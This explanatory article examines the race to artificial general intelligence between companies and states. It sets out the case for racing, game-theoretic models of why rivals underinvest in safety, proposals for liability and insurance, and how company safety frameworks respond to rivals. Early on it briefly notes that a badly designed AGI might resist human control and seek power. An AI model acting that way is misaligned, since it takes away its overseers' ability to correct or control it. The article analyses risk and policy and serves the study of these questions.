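# The Race to Artificial General Intelligence: Critiques of Competition Between Developers and States

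## What is the race to AGI, and why do some want to win it?

"The race to AGI" is what company heads, officials and their critics call the competition to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. The competitors include American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, with their governments behind them. People who want to win the race believe that whoever has AGI first could dominate everyone else, and that a win by the wrong competitor would be a catastrophe. Their critics think the competition itself is a large part of the danger.

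### AGI and the words around it

Writers on the race define AGI differently. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) require a system that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, from mathematics to literature, and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) require only that it cover most cognitive tasks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, uses a stricter definition in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), where AGI equals humans in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

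These differences matter because the definition determines what counts as winning the race. A few scholars maintain that AGI has already arrived, which would mean that someone has built it without coming to rule the world. The Commission's definition sets a much more distant goal, close to what other writers call superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human across cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that such a system might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

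Superintelligence might follow AGI quickly through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs as AI systems take over part of AI research, their successors do that work better, and the cycle repeats. AI could improve algorithms, the chips that run them and the factories that make the chips. Rendall and colleagues see the early stages of this process in the coding agents that AI engineers already rely on. Sceptics reply that even a brilliant idea must pass through procurement and production, which limits how fast AI capability can rise.

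Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers or users intend. A decisive strategic advantage is a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as enough of an advantage to achieve "complete world domination". Many people who favour racing accept that a badly designed AGI might resist human control and seek power, so they think a lead is worth having only if alignment succeeds.

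### When competition becomes a race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say an actor is racing to AGI when it makes decisions about AI development mainly to get there before others. Such an actor will avoid anything that slows its own work, whether a law or a voluntary restraint, and will try to slow its competitors. The two also argue that a race needs an end. There is no GDP race, for example, because no level of output finishes the contest. A decisive strategic advantage would end the race to AGI, since the losers could no longer catch up.

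Much of what newspapers call the AI race is ordinary market competition, which has no such end. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites several measures from *Fortune* magazine. The United States holds 74 per cent of the world's computing power for AI. Chinese open models, which anyone may download and adapt, made up 41 per cent of downloads in the previous year on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Some Chinese models handle about three quarters of the engineering tasks that one measurement firm tracks, at roughly a fifth of the cost of American ones. A country or company can lose ground on any of these measures one year and regain it the next.

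In an arms race, states build up military strength in response to one another, sometimes for decades and without a winner. Rendall and colleagues add that AI cannot be counted the way planes or missiles can, so two governments may reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay by the leader of an AI safety group at MIT, argues that comparing the race to AGI to an arms race is too generous. The winner of an arms race at least ends up better off than the loser, but the essay describes the race to AGI as a "suicide race" in which both sides lose if either one finishes.

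### Two contests, each an argument for the other

Companies are competing with one another to build AGI, and so are states. The pressure on companies is commercial. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described American developers who increasingly agreed that they might need to slow down, though none could do so alone without losing ground to competitors. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the U.S. government to back an international framework that could slow development.

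The obvious remedy for a contest among companies is a rule that binds all of them, and the standard objection is that it would not bind companies in China. OpenAI has used this objection against particular regulations, including limits on the use of copyrighted material, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) traces the argument back over years of industry efforts to hold off regulation.

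A government that wants to beat a foreign rival depends on private companies to build the technology, so it comes to treat their speed as a national asset. The Commission proposed multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. Some businesses welcomed this role. When the White House published its plan for winning the AI race in July 2025, Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, praised its "mission to win the AI race" in an endorsement archived by the American Presidency Project. Officials can now argue that companies would weaken the country by slowing down, and companies can make the same argument against regulation.

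Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, feels both pressures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of a commercial "race to the bottom", in which each party lowers its safety effort because the others might. He asks companies to practise pacing, which means slowing or timing development so that safety work can keep up. But Kumari reports that he also believes American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

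### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they reconstruct the case for it before they attack it. They treat it as a claim about self-interest: a state, usually the United States, should race because racing serves that state. A moral version, on which the whole world is better off if a democracy wins, would need further support. The self-interested case rests on four assumptions:

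1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. Some other actor is already racing, or probably will.

Proponents can cite AI developers to argue that AGI is feasible soon. By 2025 Amodei had written that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields might come "as early as 2026", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had put human-level AI three to five years away. Developers gain from high expectations, but academics without shares to sell, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have also called AGI likely within 5 to 15 years. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts produced a later estimate, a 50 per cent chance by 2047 that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks, though Rendall and colleagues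 report that estimated timelines have since shortened quickly. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. A substantial chance that AGI will arrive early is enough to support the case for racing if the stakes are as high as its other assumptions imply.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for the decisive advantage at length in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was dug in and about as large as the opposing force. A US-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes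 the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. He argues that billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would give as great an advantage as the coalition had over Iraq. He adds that a lead of a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is rapid.

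He extends the claim to nuclear weapons, which weaker states usually rely on for protection. He argues that better sensors would find submarines, swarms of tiny drones would disable launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of missile interceptors. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this and expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The Gulf War is also better evidence for victory in battle than for lasting domination, since the coalition left the Iraqi government in power.

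Most proponents think it matters who wins because they fear what a dictatorship could do with AGI. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. Aschenbrenner argues that a ruler with robotic forces that never refuse, mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection could hold power permanently. He points to the Chinese Communist Party's record of censorship, surveillance and mass detention of Uyghurs. He says he does not know what the right values are, so he wants a world that can still experiment and correct its errors, and his argument does not depend on American values being superior. A more cautious reader can agree that it matters who wins without accepting any of this, because a rival state with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat however it governed at home.

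In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged Chinese models to be at best equal to those of second-tier American laboratories, but he expected Beijing to mobilise once it grasped what AGI would mean for its power, and he saw a clear way for it to catch up. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the entire United States has, so it could build larger data centers, and it could steal algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded American companies. He had little hope of a treaty, because a party that broke one might reach superintelligence before the others could respond, and each would fear that another was about to try. He preferred that the democracies hold a comfortable lead, part of which they could use to work on safety. His argument relies on a forecast of how Beijing would react, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to pursue such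 a race.

Taken together, the four assumptions produce a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with these payoffs, of which only the order matters:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
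| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B reasons in the same way, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. The 4 in the table assumes that a lone racer wins safely and then dominates, and the 0 assumes that the loser cannot recover. Somebody who doubts either figure may rank the payoffs differently and so make a different choice.

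Proponents also argue that an aligned AGI could cure diseases and raise incomes, so every year of delay would deprive people of those benefits. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Proponents think even a short lead would be valuable if an intelligence explosion came. They also argue that alignment research needs advanced systems, first to study and eventually to do the research, so slowing AI would slow the safety work too. Amodei once agreed, and he still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because trying to solve alignment on the models of that time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But this argument supports speed only until the systems are good enough to study, and he finds the models of 2026 so instructive that he now wants extra time to learn from them.

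### From essays to official policy

*Situational Awareness* was reportedly read in Washington. In the same year, Amodei proposed a strategy he called the "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it, until even its adversaries found it better to stop competing. *The Hopium Wars* quotes this proposal in order to attack it.

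In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first American atomic bombs. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects a "DX" rating, so that suppliers would treat their orders as a national priority. It reasoned that whoever leads in key technologies tips the balance of power, though it also found that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. By February 2025 Axios (2025) was reporting a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China.

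In July 2025 the White House made this language government policy with *America's AI Action Plan*, published under the heading "Winning the Race". The plan's introduction calls victory imperative and compares the contest to the space race, and the plan promises a private sector free of "bureaucratic red tape". The goal in the Commission's report is AGI, but the plan's introduction instead aims for "the largest AI ecosystem", and says whoever has it will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. That is closer to a contest for market share, with no obvious point at which anyone has won.

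Anthropic (2026) kept to the older reasoning in a May 2026 policy paper, urging tighter controls on chips and hoping that democracies would secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and so avoid a neck-and-neck race with China. In his September essay, Amodei combined the same wish for a lead with his call for pacing. Donald Trump quickly responded on 14 September, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a post that Asianet Newsable quoted in *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. He added that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. Beijing rejected Amodei's call to keep restricting its access to AI technology and asked for cooperation over confrontation.

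Trump and Amodei both want to stay ahead, though they disagree about slowing down. Yet Trump has been open to selling China fairly advanced Nvidia chips, and Beijing has avoided buying them to build up its own industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Neither government was acting quite like a racer as defined by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, despite the rhetoric.

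### What the critics object to

Critics of the race make several separate charges:

- Rivals who fear one another spend less on safety than each of them would like.
- Fear of a foreign winner gives developers and officials a reason to keep regulators, courts and other outsiders from examining the work.
- A country that declares a race may provoke the very rival it fears.
- The winner may gain less power than it expects, and may set off a war or lose control of its own creation on the way.
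- The claim that the technology leaves no choice hides decisions that people are making.
- AGI is a goal that particular people chose, and more limited AI that humans can control might deliver most of the benefits.

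## Why would rivals spend less on safety than they want to?

Developers who fear one another can end up taking more risk than any of them would choose alone, even if none of them is reckless. Game theorists have built several models of how this happens, and in each the developers know the danger and weigh it correctly. The models differ on whether fear of a disaster can hold rivals back, and on whether rivals are safer when they can see each other's progress. These differences come from the models' assumptions, which readers can compare with the real industry.

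### Capability minus safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The journal *AI and Society* later published the model as *Racing to the precipice* (2016). It has five rules:

- Each team has a capability c, a number that chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum called µ.
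- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity, or how bad it is if a rival wins. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins. At e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

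A team with no competitors would choose complete safety, because precautions only lower its score, which doesn't matter without a rival. With competitors, a team can gain by taking fewer precautions. Suppose two teams know each other's capability, which is 0.7 for Team A and 0.5 for Team B. If both choose complete safety, A wins. But B can overtake A by choosing a safety level slightly more than 0.2 below A's.

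Say A's safety level is s. If B overtakes, its AI works with a probability of about s − 0.2, so B can expect a payoff of s − 0.2. If B stays behind, A's AI works with probability s and B values that success at 1 − e, so B can expect s × (1 − e). B has no reason to overtake when

s − 0.2 ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ 0.2 / e.

A can therefore choose a safety level of up to 0.2 / e and still win, or complete safety if 0.2 / e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any lead, with the leader's safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

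At enmity 0.25, A can choose a safety level of up to 0.8 without giving B a reason to overtake. At that level, B's expected payoff is 0.6 whether it stays behind (0.8 × 0.75) or overtakes (0.8 − 0.2). At enmity 1, A's limit falls to 0.2. The chance of disaster therefore rises from 20 to 80 per cent, although neither team has become less capable.

The teams can reach this point in small steps. At enmity 1, B drops from complete safety to 0.79 and moves just ahead. A drops to 0.98 to retake the lead, B drops to 0.77, and so on until B has no precautions left and A is at 0.2. At enmity 0.25, the same sequence stops when A reaches 0.8, because B would then rather lose to a fairly safe rival than win with a riskier AI of its own. Armstrong and colleagues call this step-by-step decline a ratchet, and it is the mechanism behind a race to the bottom.

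The formula gives some support to the case for racing. Aschenbrenner wanted the democracies to hold a comfortable lead so that they could use part of it for safety, and in this model a larger lead does increase safety. But the case for racing also assumes that the loser can never recover, which puts the enmity, e, close to 1. At that level, A needs a lead as wide as the whole gap between complete safety and no precautions before it can be completely safe. The more convinced each side is that the other's victory would be a catastrophe, the less safety a given lead provides. The model also assigns capability by chance, so it can't show whether racing would produce the lead.

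### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the average chance of disaster for three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; and everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these results when µ is 1, so that the best possible team is ahead of the worst by as much as complete safety costs:

| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
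|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, since the leader is then more likely to have a close rival. One exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

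In the model, races are safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that cannot tell a close race from an easy one must choose a single safety level for both, and cutting it would add risk even in races the team would have won anyway. Teams that know their positions can save their risk-taking for close races, where it is more likely to change who wins. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies now publish test scores for each new model, which gives them some knowledge of their relative positions.

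When µ is large, ability decides the race and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions. When µ is close to zero, the only stable outcome is that no team takes any. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that µ could be changed much except by steering research towards methods that reward risk-taking less. They had more hope for merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust between nations.

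### Why a bigger disaster may not slow anyone down

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the risk of a huge catastrophe need not make competitors cautious if it would hit all of them equally. In the theory of investment, by contrast, a company that faces a large and uncertain loss usually does better to wait and learn more.

Tan, a finance scholar, models two countries that can each deploy AGI. AGI costs I to build and is worth V to the country that deploys it. It is aligned with probability π, and if it is not aligned, both countries lose D. The country that comes second gets nothing from an aligned AGI. For example, V could be 5, with I at 1, π at one half and D at 10.

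- The country that deploys first expects 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 − 1 = −3.5.
- The country that comes second expects −0.5 × 10 = −5.

Both numbers are bad, but going first is better by 1.5. If D rises from 10 to 100, the first country expects −48.5 and the second expects −50, still a difference of 1.5. Making the catastrophe ten times as large doesn't affect the choice, because the loss from it appears in both sums and cancels out.

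With these numbers, a country that wants to avoid coming second will deploy as soon as the value of AGI, V, exceeds 2. But it expects a net gain from deploying only when V exceeds 12. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where a country deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. If D is 100, the region stretches from 2 to 102. A planner who counted both countries' losses would wait until V reached 22 with the smaller catastrophe and 202 with the larger one.

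Under nuclear deterrence, a country that does not strike first can expect to survive as long as the other side also fears retaliation, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to hold back. In Tan's race, by contrast, the country that holds back is just as exposed as the one that goes ahead.

Wanting to prevent a catastrophe can make a country race harder. Suppose each country believes that its own AGI would be aligned with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5, though at least one of them must be wrong. Going first then appears to reduce the probability of ruin by 0.1, which is worth 1 when D is 10 and 10 when D is 100. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium. When D is 10, it already equals the cost of building AGI, so a country would rather deploy an AGI of almost no economic value than let its rival go first. The countries that worry most about catastrophe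 and trust their own precautions most therefore have the strongest reason to hurry.

The weak point in Tan's argument is that he leaves out the case where neither country deploys. Neither then loses anything, and zero is better than both −3.5 and −5. He omits this case because he assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if given the chance. He acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who in 2025 modelled the choice before a race begins, found that mutual restraint can be stable when the loss from misalignment would exceed the gain from going first. So the size of the disaster is irrelevant only to somebody whose own restraint would not affect whether AGI arrives or how safe it is. A developer who thinks that rivals would also slow down, and would use the time to make their systems safer, has a reason to wait, and a larger D makes that reason stronger.

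### When rivals can watch and respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rival firms that respond to each other and can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety improves at a steady pace that neither firm controls. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of what safety can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster that grows with the gap. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's improves.

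Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both raced, and safety advances at half the top speed of development. If both firms pace themselves to match safety, their profits will grow by 5 per cent a year. Pacing is better for both if racing adds more than about a 5 per cent annual risk of disaster.

That both would gain from pacing does not yet mean that they will pace. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases:

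- When the risk is low, the firms race.
- When it is intermediate, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. A firm that pauses while its equally advanced rival keeps going loses profits without reducing the risk, because the risk depends on whoever is ahead.
- When it is high, perpetual racing is no longer stable. A firm can pause and rely on its rival's own wish to avoid the disaster.

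So a greater danger restrains these firms but makes no difference to Tan's countries. Tan's game ends with a single irreversible deployment. Fudenberg and Koh's firms compete indefinitely, and each can punish a rival that speeds up by speeding up too. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether AGI gives its first owner a decisive strategic advantage. If it does, nobody can respond to the last move, and Tan's logic applies at least near the end. If AI keeps improving without a finish line, mutual restraint is easier to sustain. People who believe in a finish line therefore have more reason to race than people who expect ordinary competition.

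Fudenberg and Koh may understate the chance of restraint, since the firms in their model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. But their findings suggest that good safety research alone may not solve the problem. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, yet in the intermediate range racing remains possible even if safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide an advance until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related result for firms that would stop if and only if their rivals did. If they cannot clearly observe who has stopped, they fall into a war of attrition, with each holding out in the hope that the other will give up first.

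This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance is safest. Their teams choose a safety level once and never get to react, so they can use information about rivals' positions only to judge whether a gamble is worth taking, which is dangerous in a close race. Firms that meet repeatedly can also use information about each other's conduct to check that everyone is keeping their word, which makes an agreement possible. Fudenberg and Koh also point to a 2024 model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which examines how uncertainty about unequal rivals affects their investment in safety.

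Tan expects both effects in turn. If inspectors can confirm that a rival is years from AGI, the leader can take its time over safety. But if inspections show that the leader is about to build AGI, the country behind may rush out an unsafe system while it still can. He therefore thinks that monitoring needs a second agreement that guarantees the loser a share of the prize.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

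Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the pressure to race. The model covers three companies in the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three. Otherwise, a company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

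| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule for all, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The companies in the top row are not careless. Each of them compares the benefit of another month of delay, which is a lower risk of catastrophe, with what it would lose by waiting. Gan calculates how large the benefit must be before a company accepts the month. If one rule bound everyone, an extra month would be worthwhile if it cut the total hazard, a running sum of the monthly risks, by 0.25 per cent, which is simply the cost of getting the money later. A racing company requires a cut of about 8.3 per cent,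 which has three parts:

- 0.25 per cent is the same cost of getting the money later.
- 0.5 per cent arises because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates and leaves the rest to its rivals.
- 7.5 per cent is the better chance of the prize that the company would give up.

In Gan's analysis, the share of the hurry due to the prize depends on which of two causes is removed first. Removing competition for the prize while companies still ignore part of the danger cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction achieved by the common rule. If companies instead first count all the danger from their own research while still competing for the prize, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and the prize accounts for only 39 per cent of the reduction. The two causes multiply each other, so there is no single correct division between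 them. The prize's average share over both orders is 65 per cent.

The inputs matter even more. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and both are judgments rather than measurements. Gan then set the pull of the prize at whatever strength would make companies spend half their computing power on research, so the 7.5 per cent was bound to be large. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the prize explains 44 per cent of the gap on average. Below about 12 per cent, no strength of prize produces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although Gan points out that the chance should be higher if one assumes a full-speed takeoff. The ranking of the outcomes is more reliable than the percentages.

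In Gan's model, catastrophe becomes much more likely when more companies compete. Two companies would put 11 per cent of their computing power into research, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. Four would put in 95 per cent, the most the model allows, with an 81 per cent chance. Each added company gives the others one more rival whose prize they can take, and in Gan's main version it also reduces the share of the danger that each company counts as its own. Gan reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found in 2026, using a different approach, that an industry divided among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

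Executives often say that it is pointless for one company to slow down alone. Gan's figures partly support this view. If one of the three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction of 18 percentage points is 27 per cent of what a rule for everyone would achieve, so slowing down alone does have some value, but the company that did it would have little hope of winning the prize.

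Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord lets each company choose its own speed, so the reward for going faster stays the same and, in the model, the race does not slow. Audits could still lead companies to spend more on safety. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the companies respond to the lower danger by racing harder, and research rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 per cent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 per cent.

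Part of this response is an artefact of Gan's model, in which companies earn nothing from customers, only from the outcome at the end. They can therefore put a quarter of their computing power into safety and three quarters into research, leaving none for paying customers. A real company that needs revenue would have less computing power to move, so it would probably offset less of the safety gain. Gan also does not measure how well the audits would work.

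Gan also finds that if every company published its research findings immediately, each would slow to the pace of the common rule, because everyone's research would advance the same frontier and no one could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published. The model leaves out foreign rivals, so it can't be used to answer the objection that a domestic rule would give China the lead.

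### Does safety always cost speed?

Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety directly from a team's score, but Trout (2025) observes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that much safety work also improves the product. A company that stopped its chatbot from inventing facts, for example, would make it safer and win customers who now hesitate to use AI for important work. Competition should push companies to take more care over faults like this, which are frequent and hurt paying customers.

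Suppose, then, that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only half a unit, because a better product makes up for the other half. The derivation for Teams A and B is the same, except that a lead of 0.2 now allows twice as much safety, which at enmity 1 is 0.4 instead of 0.2. If the better product made up for all of the lost score, both teams would choose complete safety and there would be no race to the bottom. The result of Armstrong and colleagues therefore holds in a weaker form, in which rivals neglect only the precautions whose benefit to the product doesn't make up for the lost speed.

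Trout argues that the risks developers neglect include the most dangerous ones. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no clear market advantage, because customers cannot see the benefit, the catastrophe may never come, and many of its victims would not be customers. Trout cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the question also listed everyday problems such as biased decisions, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. This is weak evidence, since the survey recorded only the experts' opinions.

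Companies also have reasons to underinvest in safety that don't depend on winning a race. Rivals may copy a safety discovery that one company paid for. The cost also comes upfront and is the same however much the company later sells, so each competitor that takes a share of the market makes that cost harder to recover. Trout adds that start-ups spending their money quickly may fear falling behind more than they fear a disaster. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that customer demand or fear of regulation may give companies some profit motive for safety, but argues that competition distorts this motive and that companies should coordinate their safety research.

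In the later models (Tan; Fudenberg and Koh; Gan), the trade-off is between speed and time to learn, not between safety features and product quality. This trade-off remains even when customers value safe products. In Gan's model, better safety research makes companies race faster, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain.

These models also assume that safety improves simply with the passing of time. Gan shows that if no safety knowledge accumulated during a delay, each added month would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. Supporters of speed make a similar argument, that researchers need advanced systems before they can learn how to align them. This objection is strongest against early delays. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 of the 18 months, when the systems are most capable, so one can argue for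 delay in those months while accepting the supporters' point about earlier years. Amodei's change of mind between 2023 and 2026 follows the same pattern.

### Customers, courts and insurers

Customers cannot be expected to reward protection against rare disasters, so an alternative is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. Liability works poorly for very large losses, because a company can lose only what it owns and has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond that. In 2025, Trout thought that the largest listed companies could pay a $20 billion claim but that many AI start-ups might not be able to. Trout does not think this is the main problem, however, and asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if the law required their companies to hold $20 billion in cash. People who believe they are deciding the fate of humanity are unlikely to change course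 over that amount.

Tan calculates that a country in his two-country race will wait as long as a planner would if it faces an extra penalty of 2D for deploying unsafe AGI, twice the loss that a catastrophe would inflict on each side. He concedes that nobody could put up that much money. A smaller penalty would still help, and he thinks it would be most useful for severe but survivable accidents. Because the worst disasters might leave no court to impose a penalty, he proposes that developers deposit the money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. He admits that a country may consider dominance worth losing even a large deposit.

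For that reason he also wants to narrow the gap between winning and losing. If the loser could count on a share, coming second would be less frightening. In the example where D is 10, a country would wait as long as the planner only if the loser received about 45 per cent of the value of AGI, or almost half if D were 100. A government that believes in a decisive strategic advantage seems unlikely to promise its rival nearly half of that value, and the rival seems unlikely to believe the promise.

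Insurance would spread a developer's liability over regular payments and give insurers a reason to prevent the catastrophes they cover. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes that the law require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably with a single specialised insurer that they might own jointly. An insurer does not care which of its customers wins the race. It can inspect them, refuse to cover those who ignore its safety code, and pay for research that any of them can use. Similarly, American car insurers jointly fund an institute that tests how well cars protect people in a crash.

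Sceptics point out that insurers have set their prices too low to win business, failed to cooperate, and encouraged customers to tick boxes instead of reducing risk. Insurance also does not cover deliberate misuse. Trout concedes that higher premiums alone would not change the reward for being first, but thinks insurers can set minimum precautions that every developer must meet.

In the example of Teams A and B, a floor on safety works very well. At enmity 1 with no floor, B abandons all precautions, and A can win only with a safety level of 0.2 or lower. If an insurer or regulator forbids anyone to go below 0.5, B can no longer do this, so A can choose 0.7 and still win. The chance of disaster falls from 80 to 30 per cent. A floor helps less with Gan's companies, because they respond to higher safety spending by putting more computing power into research. A floor protects people best when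 cutting precautions is the main way to go faster, and less well when a company can also speed up by using more chips.

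## Has competition changed what AI companies do about safety?

AI companies write most of their own safety rules. Since 2023 the leading companies have loosened some of those rules and failed to keep some promises, and in 2026 they stopped work on some of their most capable models. Critics take the loosened rules and unkept promises as signs of a race to the bottom, while defenders point to the pauses. Either side can be wrong about the cause, because a company may also change course when testing gets cheaper, when its executives fall out, or when one of its own systems does something alarming. Rivalry is the most likely cause when a company names its rivals as the reason, and a fair guess when a decision would make little sense for a company without competitors.

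### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI warned that the last stage of AGI development might leave no time for adequate precautions. The company promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company that sincerely makes this promise has no enmity towards a careful rival, so the rival can take every precaution without worrying that the company will overtake it.

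OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to building AGI to meet the condition. By 2026, anyone who believed Amodei's early forecasts and trusted Anthropic could have argued that Anthropic met it. OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing at the end of that year.

OpenAI's later rules respond to rivals in a different way. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability, which are helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. It sets two levels for each, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level needs them during development, which OpenAI promises to halt until it has worked out what the safeguards should be.

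The April 2025 version also deals with a developer who releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own safeguards, on three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must announce the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to prove this.

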